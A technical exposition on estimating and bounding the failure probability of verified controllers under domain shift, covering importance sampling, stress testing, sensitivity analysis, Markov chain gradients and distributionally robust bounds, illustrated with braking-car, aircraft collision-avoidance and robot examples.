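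Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a formally verified controller under domain shift. In the MountainCar problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that a neural network controller earns a reward above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4 if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues instead gave the car a random starting velocity with mean 0 and variance 0.0001. The reward fell to 90 or below in 0.0016% of 50 million plain Monte Carlo runs.

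Like a proof for a single friction value, this certificate covers none of the runs under a continuous distribution, so its upper bound on the failure probability is 1. Yet the controller succeeded in more than 99.99% of the runs. In this case the proof was of very little use for predicting how the controller would perform just outside its certified set, and estimating the failure probability required simulation.

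Sinha and colleagues then gave each method the same number of simulator calls, 50,000 to 100,000 depending on the problem, and measured its mean squared relative error over ten trials. The two rockets in the table have to land within 15 m of a target in gusty wind described by 100 random numbers.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
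| Verified MountainCar | 0.000016 | 0.241 | 0.542 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 0.000023 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 0.00024 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The squared error of plain Monte Carlo is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so dividing it by another method's squared error gives the factor by which that method reduces the runs needed. Neural bridge sampling reduced them by a factor of about 108 for Rocket 1 and 11 for Rocket 2, but only 2.6 for the verified controller. Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on the verified controller. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the very irregular shape of the failure region, which the random moves explore poorly.

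These ratios are rough because they come from only ten trials. With p = 0.000016 and at most 100,000 runs, the variance formula gives an expected squared error of at least 0.62 for plain Monte Carlo. The measured error of 0.241 was therefore low by chance, and the saving on MountainCar is probably larger than 2.6.

### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem in which a program controls the disturbances. The program receives a small penalty at each step, larger for less likely disturbances, and a very large one if the run ends without a failure. Because the step penalties are based on the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, the most probable path to failure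 gets the best score.

A search for the most likely failure returns a single path and its likelihood. Unless the search has stopped at a local optimum, no other failure path is more likely, but the total failure probability can still be much higher than the likelihood of this path. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and a million other failure paths each have a probability of one in a billion. The total failure probability is then about 0.001, roughly a thousand times that of the path found. A domain shift can also greatly increase the total without changing which path is most likely.

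Searching for failures is still useful when plain simulation finds none. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial autonomous trucking system using adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model trained to produce varied failures. Both methods found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins where plain Monte Carlo found none. These searches don't estimate the probability of failure, but engineers can use the failures they find to decide where to centre an importance-sampling distribution, which does.

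### One batch of runs for many distributions

Simulating a new batch for every setting is expensive, and often unnecessary. The importance-sampling formula works for any target distribution, so engineers can record the conditions and outcome of each run once and recompute only the weights. Replacing D with a shifted distribution D′ gives an estimate of p(D′) with no new simulation. (The same runs can also yield derivatives of the failure probability.)

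How well this works depends on which way the engineers reweight. For the braking car, suppose that they draw 100,000 runs with one mean deceleration and use them to estimate the crash probability at another. The standard deviation is 0.5 throughout. The relative errors are:

| Mean used for the runs (m/s²) | Error at a mean of 7 | Error at a mean of 6.5 | Error at a mean of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 99% | 120% |
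| 6 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 22% | 19% | 15% |

Reweighting from 7 to 6 gives a run with value *a* the weight exp(26 − 4*a*). The batch contains 1.1 crashes on average, and each has a weight of at least 657. There is a one-in-three chance that the batch contains no crashes, and then both the estimate for every target and the standard error calculated from the data are zero.

Reweighting from a mean of 6 to a mean of 7 inverts the weight. The batch contains about 1,240 crashes, and none counts for more than 0.0015 of a run. Because the estimate averages many small contributions, its error is only about 3%. Without reweighting, engineers would need about 95 million runs at a mean of 7 to get the same error. They should therefore draw the runs from the harsher end of the range they want to study.

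Going far beyond that range is a mistake, as the last row of the table shows. At a mean of 3, nearly every run crashes, but mostly at decelerations that almost never occur on the milder roads. On those roads, where the mean is 7, about 97% of crashes happen at decelerations between 4.5 and 4.878, and only about 130 of the 100,000 runs sampled at a mean of 3 fall in that interval. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for rare outputs of language models. If the sampling distribution puts too little probability on the failures that matter under the original distribution, a few weights become very large and the estimate can collapse, even though failures have become more frequent.

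A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, does not detect this. It divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights to estimate how many unweighted runs the batch is equivalent to. For the braking car, it is about 1,800 out of 100,000 both from 7 to 6 and from 6 to 7, although one estimate is useless and the other is good. It is more informative to count the failed runs and check whether a few of them carry most of their combined weight.

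Weights also become more extreme in long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. For example, a pilot might respond wrongly in 20% of the seconds in a 40-second encounter, with each error independent of the others. Reweighting to an error rate of 25% gives a mean squared weight of 1.9, so if failures are spread evenly across the weights, engineers need about twice as many runs. The extra runs are worthwhile, since the simulation lemma in the previous section could only limit the increase in failure probability to 0.87 for the same shift. For an error rate of 40%, the mean squared weight is about 7,500, and running a new batch of simulations takes less computation.

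The binomial interval does not apply to weighted runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs, and also points to general inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, that cover weighted averages. Hoeffding's inequality requires an upper limit on the weighted outcomes. Engineers can get one by drawing a tenth of the runs from the target distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 10.

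Reweighting cannot make up for conditions that the batch never included. If every simulated car had brakes that respond instantly, no run includes a delay of a tenth of a second, and computing the likelihood ratio for that delay would require dividing by zero. The software may give no warning. If all the decelerations in a batch are between 5 and 9, it contains no crashes, so the estimated crash probability is zero for every target distribution, including one with a mean of 6, where the true probability is 1.2%. Engineers therefore have to plan the batch so that it varies every parameter that might later shift, over the whole range that it might reach.

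### Collision-avoidance logic outside its own model

Aviation researchers ran experiments of this kind early on. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) used a simple probabilistic model of two aircraft to compute when a system should tell a pilot to climb or descend. The logic was optimised rather than formally verified, but it had a different mathematical guarantee. Within the model, no other logic with the same alert rate could have a lower conflict rate, apart from errors due to the grid used in the computation.

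They then tested the logic on a much more detailed model, which Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of US radar data collected by more than 120 sensors. The model includes turns and changes of speed, and the simulation added sensor noise. The researchers used importance sampling to generate 500,000 encounters, favouring those likely to end in a near mid-air collision. They compared the logic with TCAS, the system that large airliners carry to avoid collisions. The intruding aircraft had no collision-avoidance system.

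Without a collision avoidance system, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00311 per encounter. The optimised logic reduced it to 0.000424 and TCAS to 0.000172. The optimised logic alerted the pilot in only 13.1% of encounters, against 51.1% for TCAS. It was also more likely to cause a near mid-air collision that would not otherwise have happened (0.000085, against 0.000036 for TCAS).

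The logic kept most of its benefit in an environment that its model did not describe, but its proof of optimality did not establish how it would compare with TCAS there. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the researchers tested only one setting of the penalty for alerting and the logic lacked some of the advisories available to TCAS, such as reversing an earlier instruction.

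*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) gives a cleaner comparison because it varies only the simulated pilot. One pilot always responds after a fixed delay. The other two respond to a first advisory after a random delay that averages about five seconds. When the advisory changes, one of these two may keep following the old advisory for a while, and the other may stop following advisories altogether. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer optimised a separate logic for each pilot and tested every logic with all three pilots, using half a million encounters. The table gives the probability of a near mid-air collision for two of these logics and for TCAS.

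| Simulated pilot | Logic optimised for the fixed delay | Logic optimised for a pilot who may stop responding | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 0.000058 | 0.000059 | 0.000113 |
| May keep following the old advisory | 0.000093 | 0.000065 | 0.000206 |
| May stop responding | 0.000140 | 0.000072 | 0.000269 |

The logic optimised for a fixed delay became 61% and 142% more likely to allow a near-collision with the other pilots. The risk with TCAS also rose, by 82% and 138%, so these pilots are harder to protect, and the increase can't be attributed just to relying on one exact model. In the middle column, the risk rises by only about 23% between the easiest and the hardest pilot. Modelling the random response made the logic less sensitive to the shift and added almost no risk when the pilot was predictable. The standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so the large increases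 are real, but the small differences in the middle column may be noise.

### Current practice in aviation

These methods are now routine for collision-avoidance systems. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, an October 2025 review by Katz, Moss and colleagues, describes how developers validated TCAS and its successor, ACAS X. The developers start with an encounter model, a probability distribution over how pairs of aircraft behave near each other, and estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision by Monte Carlo simulation. If that probability is one in a billion, they need billions of plain runs, so they use importance sampling instead. They choose q with the help of the cross-entropy method, which adjusts it over several rounds.

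Developers also stress-test the systems, both by manually varying vertical speeds, accelerations and miss distances and by using adaptive stress testing. Researchers have applied formal methods too, and the neural networks that compress the ACAS X decision tables were among the first that researchers tried to verify.

Flight tests check the simulators as well as the aircraft systems. For ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. A nine-month trial in ordinary operations then showed that further changes were needed. After deployment, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report every time they issue an avoidance advisory, and analysts use these reports to find problems that did not show up in the models.

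All of these estimates depend on the encounter model. There may be too little data to build one for new kinds of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues say that developers must then rely on expert judgement. TCAS has already undergone a domain shift. Its designers assumed the traffic densities of the 1990s, and it began to issue many unnecessary alerts as traffic increased.

Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticises validation studies for simulating very large sets of encounters with limited attention to sensor errors and variation in how pilots respond. Adding encounters narrows the confidence interval around an estimate for the simulated pilots and sensors, but doesn't show how the estimate would change with other pilots or worse sensors.

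## Local sensitivity of failure probability to one parameter

Local sensitivity is the derivative of the failure probability, or of its logarithm, with respect to one parameter of the environment distribution. Early in a project, when engineers often don't know how large a shift will be or which parameter will change, it helps them decide which parameters to measure carefully. Reweighting gives the failure probability for a particular shift, but engineers have to specify that shift first.

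For the braking car, let μ be the mean deceleration. At the nominal value of 7 m/s², the crash probability p is 0.000011 and its derivative dp/dμ is −0.000098 per m/s². That looks negligible, but only because p is so small. Dividing by p gives the derivative of the logarithm:

d(log p)/dμ = (dp/dμ) / p = −8.9 per m/s².

Lowering the mean by just 0.1 m/s² therefore multiplies the crash probability by about e^0.89, or 2.4.

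The log derivative suits rare failures because it measures relative change. If one controller fails once in a million runs and another once in a thousand, and the same small shift would double both probabilities, their log derivatives are the same but their ordinary derivatives differ by a factor of 1,000.

### The average score of the failing runs

Let η be any parameter of the environment distribution D, such as its mean. As before, f(θ) is the chance that a run with conditions θ fails, so

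p(η) = ∫ f(θ) D_η(θ) dθ.

Only D depends on η. The derivative of log D is the derivative of D divided by D, which means that

dp/dη = ∫ f(θ) · [∂ log D_η(θ)/∂η] · D_η(θ) dθ.

Statisticians call the term in square brackets the score. It is positive for conditions that become more likely as η rises and negative for those that become less likely. After division by p, the product f·D_η/p is the density of θ among the failing runs, so

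d(log p)/dη = the average score over the failing runs.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for the mean is (*a* − μ)/σ². The braking car's crashes happen at an average deceleration of 4.77 m/s², so their average score is (4.77 − 7)/0.25 = −8.9.

Engineers can apply this identity to runs they already have. The scores of the crashes differ little, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so ten crashes are enough to estimate the log derivative to within about 1.5%. The same crashes give p itself only to within about 32%. Most of the computation goes into obtaining crashes. Importance sampling helps with this, as long as engineers weight each failing run by its likelihood ratio.

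*Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (Beh and Morio, 2026) derives the best sampling distribution for estimating a probability and its sensitivity from one batch. This distribution contains only failing runs and gives more weight to those with large scores. For the braking car, where the scores are nearly equal, it is almost the same as the best distribution for estimating p alone.

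The score for the standard deviation is (*a* − μ)²/σ³ − 1/σ, and its average over the crashes is 38 per m/s². Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.55 m/s² makes a crash 5.2 times as likely, the same effect as lowering the mean by 0.19 m/s². An engineer who measured only average friction at a new site would not detect this change in the standard deviation.

A verified controller's certificate can give a first estimate of the sensitivity without simulation. The car's crash probability is at most the probability that *a* falls below 5, and the log derivative of that bound is −8.5 per m/s². The remaining −0.5 arises because the fraction of runs outside the certified set that crash also changes with the mean. That fraction changes slowly here, but it may change faster for other controllers.

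A more obvious way to estimate a derivative is to simulate at two nearby settings and divide the difference in failure probability by the difference between the settings. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, warn that this often gives spurious results. Suppose engineers simulate a million runs at each of two means, 6.99 and 7.01, using the same random numbers for both. On average, about two runs will crash at one mean but not at the other. There is a 14% chance that none will, in which case the estimated derivative is zero. A wider gap between the means produces more of these runs but adds bias.

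The score identity applies only to parameters of the distribution, so it does not cover the car's speed, which is fixed at 20 m/s and affects the crash probability by changing the stopping distance. For parameters like this, Au and Cao prove that the derivative of p is the probability density of the response at the failure threshold, multiplied by the average rate at which the response changes with the parameter there. The response here is the stopping distance and the threshold is 41 m. The density at 41 m is 0.0000117 per metre, and each extra metre per second of speed adds 4.1 m to a 41 m stop, so the derivative is 0.000048 per m/s. Driving 1 km/h faster makes a crash about three times as likely.

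In practice no simulated run lands exactly on the threshold, so Au and Cao use runs close to it and weight each one by its distance from the threshold. They obtain these runs with a form of splitting.

Their formula also covers the brake delay missing from the model. At zero delay, the log derivative of the crash probability is 21 per second, so a delay of a tenth of a second should make a crash about eight times as likely. This agrees with the increase calculated earlier.

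### Extrapolating to larger shifts

The derivative gives the rate at which the failure probability p changes at the nominal setting. Two simple ways to extrapolate from it are a straight line, which adds the same amount to p for every unit of shift, and an exponential, which multiplies p by the same factor for every unit. The table also includes an exponential that allows for curvature.

| Mean of *a* (m/s²) | Straight line | Exponential | Exponential with curvature | True crash probability |
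|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.000021 | 0.000027 | 0.000026 | 0.000026 |
| 6.5 | 0.00006 | 0.00095 | 0.00059 | 0.00059 |
| 6 | 0.00011 | 0.08 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |

At a mean of 6, the straight line is too low by a factor of more than 100, and the exponential is too high by a factor of nearly 7. The exponential overshoots because the log derivative shrinks in magnitude as crashes become more common, from −8.9 at a mean of 7 to −5.2 at 6 and −1.9 at 5.

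The curvature correction uses the second derivative of log p, which equals the variance of the score over the failing runs plus the average derivative of the score. For the car this is 0.17 − 4, or about −3.8, and it can be estimated from the same crashes. The correction works so well here because the logarithm of a normal distribution's tail is close to a parabola. It could be much less accurate with another distribution or a more complicated failure region.

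Local sensitivity can also miss a danger completely. On a road where *a* is uniformly distributed between 5 and 9, no run crashes, and a tiny change in the mean causes no crashes either, so p and its derivative are both zero. If the range moves down by 0.5, 9.5% of runs crash. A small derivative is therefore weak evidence of safety under larger shifts. The derivative is better used to choose which parameters to study first with simulations at the shifted settings.

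### A bound for all failures of equal rarity

Estimating the average score requires failing runs, which may take a long time to find. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) gives an upper limit on this average that requires only the failure probability and the distribution. The limit holds for every event with that probability, regardless of the controller or where its failures lie.

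They derive it from a family of distances between distributions, but there is a shorter route. Let W be the score, with its sign chosen so that a positive average means more failures, and let S be its average over the failing runs. For any positive number α:

1. The exponential function is convex, so e^(αS) is at most the average of e^(αW) over the failing runs.
2. Failing runs make up a fraction p of all runs, and e^(αW) is never negative. Its average over the failing runs is therefore at most E[e^(αW)]/p, where E is the average over all runs.
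3. Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives S ≤ (log E[e^(αW)] + log(1/p)) / α.

The analyst then picks the α that makes the right-hand side smallest. For the mean of a normal distribution, log E[e^(αW)] is α²/(2σ²), and the bound becomes

S ≤ √(2 log(1/p)) / σ.

For the braking car, the bound is 9.6 per m/s², 7% above the true size of 8.9. (The paper's Gaussian example appears to misprint 2M as 2M + 1, where M is log(1/p).) The bound is close because the car crashes only when its deceleration is in the extreme lower tail of the distribution, and no other set of decelerations with the same probability is more sensitive to the mean.

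An older bound uses the Fisher information, which is the variance of the score over all runs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the log derivative is at most √((1 − p)/p) times the square root of the Fisher information. For the car, this gives about 600 per m/s². The average score over crashes could only be that large if the average deceleration in those crashes were −143 m/s², which means the car would be accelerating towards the obstacle at more than 14 times the acceleration due to gravity. The bound grows like 1/√p, so it is loosest for the safest controllers. When p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the Fisher bound rises from 2,000 to 63,000, while the bound of Dupuis and colleagues rises only from 10.5 to 12.9.

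They propose using their bound to screen out parameters that cannot matter much before running a rare-event simulation. The bound also limits the effect of larger shifts, because it holds at every mean between the old and new values. Integrating it over the shift shows that √(2 log(1/p)) falls by at most 1/σ per unit. Moving the mean from 7 to 6 lowers this quantity from 4.78 to no less than 2.78, so p is at most 0.021. The true value is 0.0124. The same limit applies to any controller with the same nominal failure probability, but only when the shift is in the mean. A later section bounds the failure probability over all distributions within a given distance.

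### Ranking parameters with existing runs

Engineers can also rank parameters by how much a shift of a specified size changes the failure probability. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) does this by changing the distribution of one input at a time. If P is the original failure probability and P′ the new one, the index is P′/P − 1 when the probability rises and 1 − P/P′ when it falls. An index of 1 means the probability doubled, and −1 means it halved. P′ is calculated by reweighting the runs that gave P, so the ranking needs no new simulation.

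Many distributions have a mean of 6, so "shift the mean to 6" does not specify one. Lemaître and colleagues choose the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log likelihood ratio. Its density is the original density multiplied by e^(λx) and rescaled, with λ set to produce the required mean. A normal distribution keeps its shape and moves to the new mean, while a uniform distribution keeps its range but becomes denser towards one end.

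In one case study by Lemaître and colleagues, a river floods an industrial site when the water rises above a dyke. The water level depends on the flow rate, the friction of the riverbed and the height of the bed at each end of the river section. Out of 100,000 simulations, about 86 ended in a flood. The researchers shifted the mean of each input by up to one standard deviation in either direction. Flow rate and friction had large effects of similar size on the flood probability, and the two bed heights had almost none. With so few floods, the confidence intervals for the important and unimportant inputs overlapped for shifts smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

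By contrast, a standard engineering method that replaces the failure boundary with a flat surface assigned friction an importance of 0.725 and flow rate only 0.246. An engineer relying on this method might have put too little effort into measuring the flow rate.

A derivative can miss the effect of a large shift, as another of their examples shows. The example uses a mathematical test function with three inputs, each uniform between −π and π, and a failure probability of about 0.006. Failures occur when the third input is near either end of its range. Because the two ends are symmetrical, the derivative of the failure probability with respect to that input's mean is zero, yet moving the mean by 3 in either direction makes failure about 11 times as likely.

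Shifting every input's mean by the same percentage doesn't give a fair comparison. A 10% shift would move a normal input with mean 1 by 0.1 and another with mean 10,000 by 1,000, even if both have a standard deviation of 1. Lemaître and colleagues measured shifts in standard deviations for the flood, but they note that comparison is still a problem when some inputs are bounded and others are not. In *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013), a study of leaks from underground carbon dioxide stores, Sergienko, Lemaître and colleagues instead changed every input by the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) uses the Fisher distance, which measures how easily data could distinguish two distributions, and *Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions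 and robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2024) extends this approach to distributions with cut-off tails. These methods make shifts comparable in size but don't establish which shifts are likely. For example, friction may change by three standard deviations every winter while another parameter hardly changes.

When a simulator is too slow to produce many failures, engineers can study a less extreme outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles* (Sueur, Iooss and Delage, 2017) uses 1,000 runs of a model of a power-plant component with nine uncertain inputs. It measures how shifts in the input distributions affect the temperature that 5% of runs exceed, so about 50 runs lie above the threshold. For a controller, engineers could use a low quantile of the safety margin. The ranking of inputs by their effect on that quantile may not hold for failures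 if failures occur under different conditions.

### Gradients of Markov chain models

When a controller and its environment form a Markov chain, engineers can calculate the derivatives exactly. Let x be the list of failure probabilities from each state that is neither failed nor safely finished. Let A contain the probabilities of moving between these states, and b the probability of failing in the next step from each one. The equations behind probabilistic model checking are then

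x = Ax + b, with the solution x = (I − A)⁻¹b,

where I is the identity matrix. Differentiating both sides with respect to a parameter, and writing ∂ for the derivative, gives ∂x = (∂A)x + A∂x + ∂b. Collecting the terms in ∂x,

(I − A)∂x = (∂A)x + ∂b.

This is another linear system with the same matrix, so one derivative takes about as much work as the failure probability.

The derivative of the overall failure probability is a sum over states. Each state contributes its expected number of visits, multiplied by the rate at which the parameter raises the failure probability through its effect on the next step alone. A parameter therefore matters if it makes transitions to dangerous states more likely from states that the system visits often.

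### A robot with failing perception

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) describes a robot whose neural network loses accuracy when the environment changes. At each step along its path, another robot appears nearby with probability 0.8, and in a quarter of those cases moving on would cause a collision. The network uses the other robot's position, heading, speed and rate of turn to predict whether there would be a collision. The controller then either moves or waits and checks again.

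On the original test data, the network missed 4.8% of collisions and raised false alarms in 12.7% of safe cases. Fan and Lin put these error rates into a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM gave a 93.51% probability that the robot completes a step safely, above the required 90%. On data collected after a shift, the network missed 92.3% of collisions and raised false alarms in 16.7% of safe cases. With the same controller, the safety probability fell to 78.78%.

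They call this a decrease of about 15%, which is correct in percentage points (14.7). The relative decrease is 15.8%. The failure probability shows the damage more clearly, since it rose 3.3-fold, from 6.5% to 21.2%.

A chain with a single undecided state, in which the other robot is nearby, reproduces both results. Let m be the rate of missed collisions and g the rate of false alarms. Assume that the robot always moves when the network predicts no collision, and moves 20% of the time when it predicts one. (The paper lists the two settings as 0 and 1, which do not reproduce its figures in this chain.) On each check, the robot collides with probability u and passes safely with probability s, where

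u = 0.25 × (m + 0.2(1 − m)) and s = 0.75 × ((1 − g) + 0.2g).

Otherwise it waits and checks again, so x = (1 − u − s)x + u. This gives x = u/(u + s), and the failure probability for the whole step is 0.8x.

At the original error rates, the derivative of the failure probability is 0.200 with respect to the missed-collision rate m and 0.053 with respect to the false-alarm rate g. An extra percentage point of missed collisions therefore raises the failure probability nearly four times as much as an extra point of false alarms. False alarms increase the risk because they make the robot wait and check again, and each new check is another chance to miss a collision.

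Here, unlike in the braking car example, the straight line is more accurate than the exponential. It predicts a failure probability of 24% after the shift, close to the true 21%, while the exponential predicts about 100%. This is because failures were already fairly common and their probability changes almost in proportion to the miss rate. Extrapolating from the log derivative works well when a shift moves the tail of a distribution, but not for every parameter.

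The calculation changes only the network's error rates and keeps the share of encounters that would end in a collision at 25%. In the data collected after the shift, that share was 52%. If the share is also 52% in the new environment, the same chain gives a failure probability of 43%.

Fan and Lin also simulated about 150,000 steps in two kinds of changed environment. Without repairs, the network was right about 70% of the time, and the robot completed 78.6% and 82.5% of steps safely. With a network that guessed at random and was right only half the time, the robot completed more steps safely, 81.2% and 84.1%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor measure of safety when one kind is much more dangerous. Retraining the network and recalculating the controller whenever accuracy fell below 90% raised the share of safe steps to 90.5% and 91.3%, just above the requirement.

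*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) prepares for such changes by estimating perception errors separately for each environment condition and building a Markov chain for each. This avoids extrapolation only for conditions in which someone has collected data.

### Larger models

Realistic chains can have millions of states and thousands of parameters. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, developed a way to find the parameters with the largest derivatives without calculating all of them. Their method lets a linear program choose the parameters. In a model of a vehicle crossing slippery terrain, with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, solving the chain took 903 seconds. Finding the largest derivative took another 1,550 seconds. They estimate that calculating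 every derivative separately would have taken about 37,000 seconds, or ten hours. (For a single failure probability, the visit-count formula needs just one extra linear system, however many parameters there are.)

The parameter with the largest derivative isn't always the one to measure next. In a small version of the terrain problem, Badings and colleagues estimated the vehicle's chance of slipping on five types of ground. The expected journey time was most sensitive to the fourth type, but they already had 60 measurements of it and only 12 of the first. They replaced each probability with an interval that narrows with more data, and differentiated the worst-case journey time with respect to the number of measurements. One more measurement of the first type would lower the worst-case journey time by 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for the fourth. Choosing measurements this way tightened the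 worst-case bound faster than three other strategies in two larger tests, including a drone model with 1,053 parameters.

Intervals make the chain much harder to solve. A version with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters took 340 seconds, and one with 80,000 states exceeded the one-hour limit. Once the chain is solved, the derivatives are quick to compute. The largest took 3.5 seconds in the 20,000-state model.

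Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, simulate paths through the chain and apply the score identity to each one, which avoids solving the linear system. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so its score is the sum of the scores of its steps. The average over paths of score times reward is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. For a failure probability, the reward is 1 for a failing path and 0 for any other.

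For example, suppose a pilot has a 20% chance of responding wrongly in each second of a 40-second encounter, and the errors are independent. The score for the error rate is the number of errors minus the expected 8, divided by 0.2 × 0.8. If the encounters that end in collision contain 12 errors on average, the log derivative of the collision probability is 4/0.16 = 25. Raising the error rate by one percentage point would then make a collision about 28% more likely.

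With 100,000 paths, the estimated gradient differed from the exact one by about 5% of its length, and a million paths reduced the error to 1.3%. In a test with 100 parameters, an exact solver needed more than 200 seconds once the chain reached about 260,000 states. The computation needed for sampling depends mainly on path length. The method also works with continuous states, which most vehicle and aircraft simulators use, as long as the software can compute the step probabilities and their derivatives.

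Gall and colleagues tested the method on expected rewards, not on rare failures. For a well-verified controller, few if any sampled paths would fail, so engineers would have to combine the method with importance sampling or splitting.

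## Worst-case failure probability within a given distance

To reweight runs or differentiate the failure probability, engineers have to specify what changes, such as the mean, the spread or an error rate. If they know only roughly how different the new environment is, they can instead calculate the highest failure probability among all distributions within a chosen distance of the nominal one. These distributions form the ambiguity set. If the true distribution is in the set, its failure probability can't exceed that maximum.

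Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Knowing the mean and variance of the braking car's deceleration likewise gives a bound on its crash probability. If the mean at a new site is 6 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s², but the shape of the distribution is unknown, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the crash probability to 0.17. If the distribution were normal, the probability would be 0.0124. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so ambiguity sets defined by moments always contain some implausible distributions. An ambiguity set defined by distance from the nominal distribution has an adjustable radius, and it shrinks to the nominal distribution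 alone as the radius goes to zero.

### Total variation

Total variation, as in the simulation lemmas, is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Failure is an event, so a shift of at most ε raises the failure probability by at most ε:

p′ ≤ p + ε.

If some conditions always lead to failure, a distribution in the set can reach this limit by moving probability ε from safe runs to those conditions. When the car's mean deceleration falls from 7 to 6, a drop of two standard deviations, the distance is 0.68. The bound on the crash probability is therefore also 0.68, about 55 times the true value.

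The controller's nominal failure rate hardly affects this bound. The bound is 0.68 for a controller that fails once in a million nominal runs and for one that fails once in a thousand.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log likelihood ratio over the shifted distribution. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose that the shifted failure probability is q. The smallest divergence that can produce it comes from multiplying the probability of every failing run by q/p and that of every safe run by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Any unevenness within either group would add divergence without changing q. The divergence is then

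q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the worst-case failure probability is the largest q that keeps this within the radius η.

For the braking car, a radius of 0.01 nats allows the crash probability to rise from 0.000011 to 0.0023. Lowering the mean deceleration by 0.07 m/s² uses the same 0.01 nats but raises the crash probability only to 0.000020. The bound is much higher because the worst distribution makes every crash about 210 times as likely and every other run only 0.2% less likely. Rain would not change the distribution this way, because a road that made decelerations of 4.8 m/s² much more common would also make 5.2 m/s² more common.

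When η is much larger than p, the bound depends mainly on η. If the controller's nominal failure probability were 1,000 times lower, the worst case at 0.01 nats would still be 0.00096, only 2.4 times lower. Halving the radius instead would reduce the worst case by about 43%. Engineers who want a better bound should usually learn more about the new environment before they improve a controller that is already very safe.

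A proof alone gives nearly the same worst-case crash probability as knowing the exact nominal crash probability. The car can crash only outside its certified set, which it leaves with nominal probability 0.000032. Using that figure for p gives a worst case of 0.25 at a distance of 2 nats, compared with 0.22 using the exact crash probability, and requires no simulated crashes.

### Lam's expansion and where it fails

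Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, solves the KL problem for any cost h, such as a waiting time in a queue. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(βh), where the radius determines β. If h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the rule above, with one factor for failing runs and another for safe ones. For a small radius, Lam expands the worst case as

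E[h] + √(2 Var(h) η) + κ₃η / (3 Var(h)) + …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of h from its mean. Engineers can estimate all these quantities from nominal runs. For a yes/no failure, the expansion becomes

p + √(2p(1 − p)η) + (1 − 2p)η/3 + …

The table compares it with the exact worst case for the braking car.

| Radius (nats) | Fall in the mean with that divergence (m/s²) | Exact worst case | Expansion to the √η term | Expansion to the η term |
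|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 0.0023 | 0.000030 | 0.000027 | 0.000030 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0023 | 0.00048 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0066 | 0.67 |

Relative to p, the terms of the expansion scale as successive powers of √(η/p). The expansion is accurate when the radius is about equal to the failure probability and inaccurate when the radius is hundreds of times larger. In the last row, the √η version gives 0.0066, below the 0.0124 that a mean of 6 produces, so a certificate based on it would be false. Lam proves the expansion only for radii close to zero, and for yes/no failures the exact equation is easy to solve anyway.

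The expansion is more useful for long runs with a new random input at every step. Lam assumes that the inputs are independent and that the shift changes their distribution in the same way at every step. These constraints make the exact problem very hard, but the √η term remains simple, becoming √(2 Var(g) η). Here η is now the divergence per step, and g(x) is the sum, over all steps, of the expected cost given that the input at that step is x.

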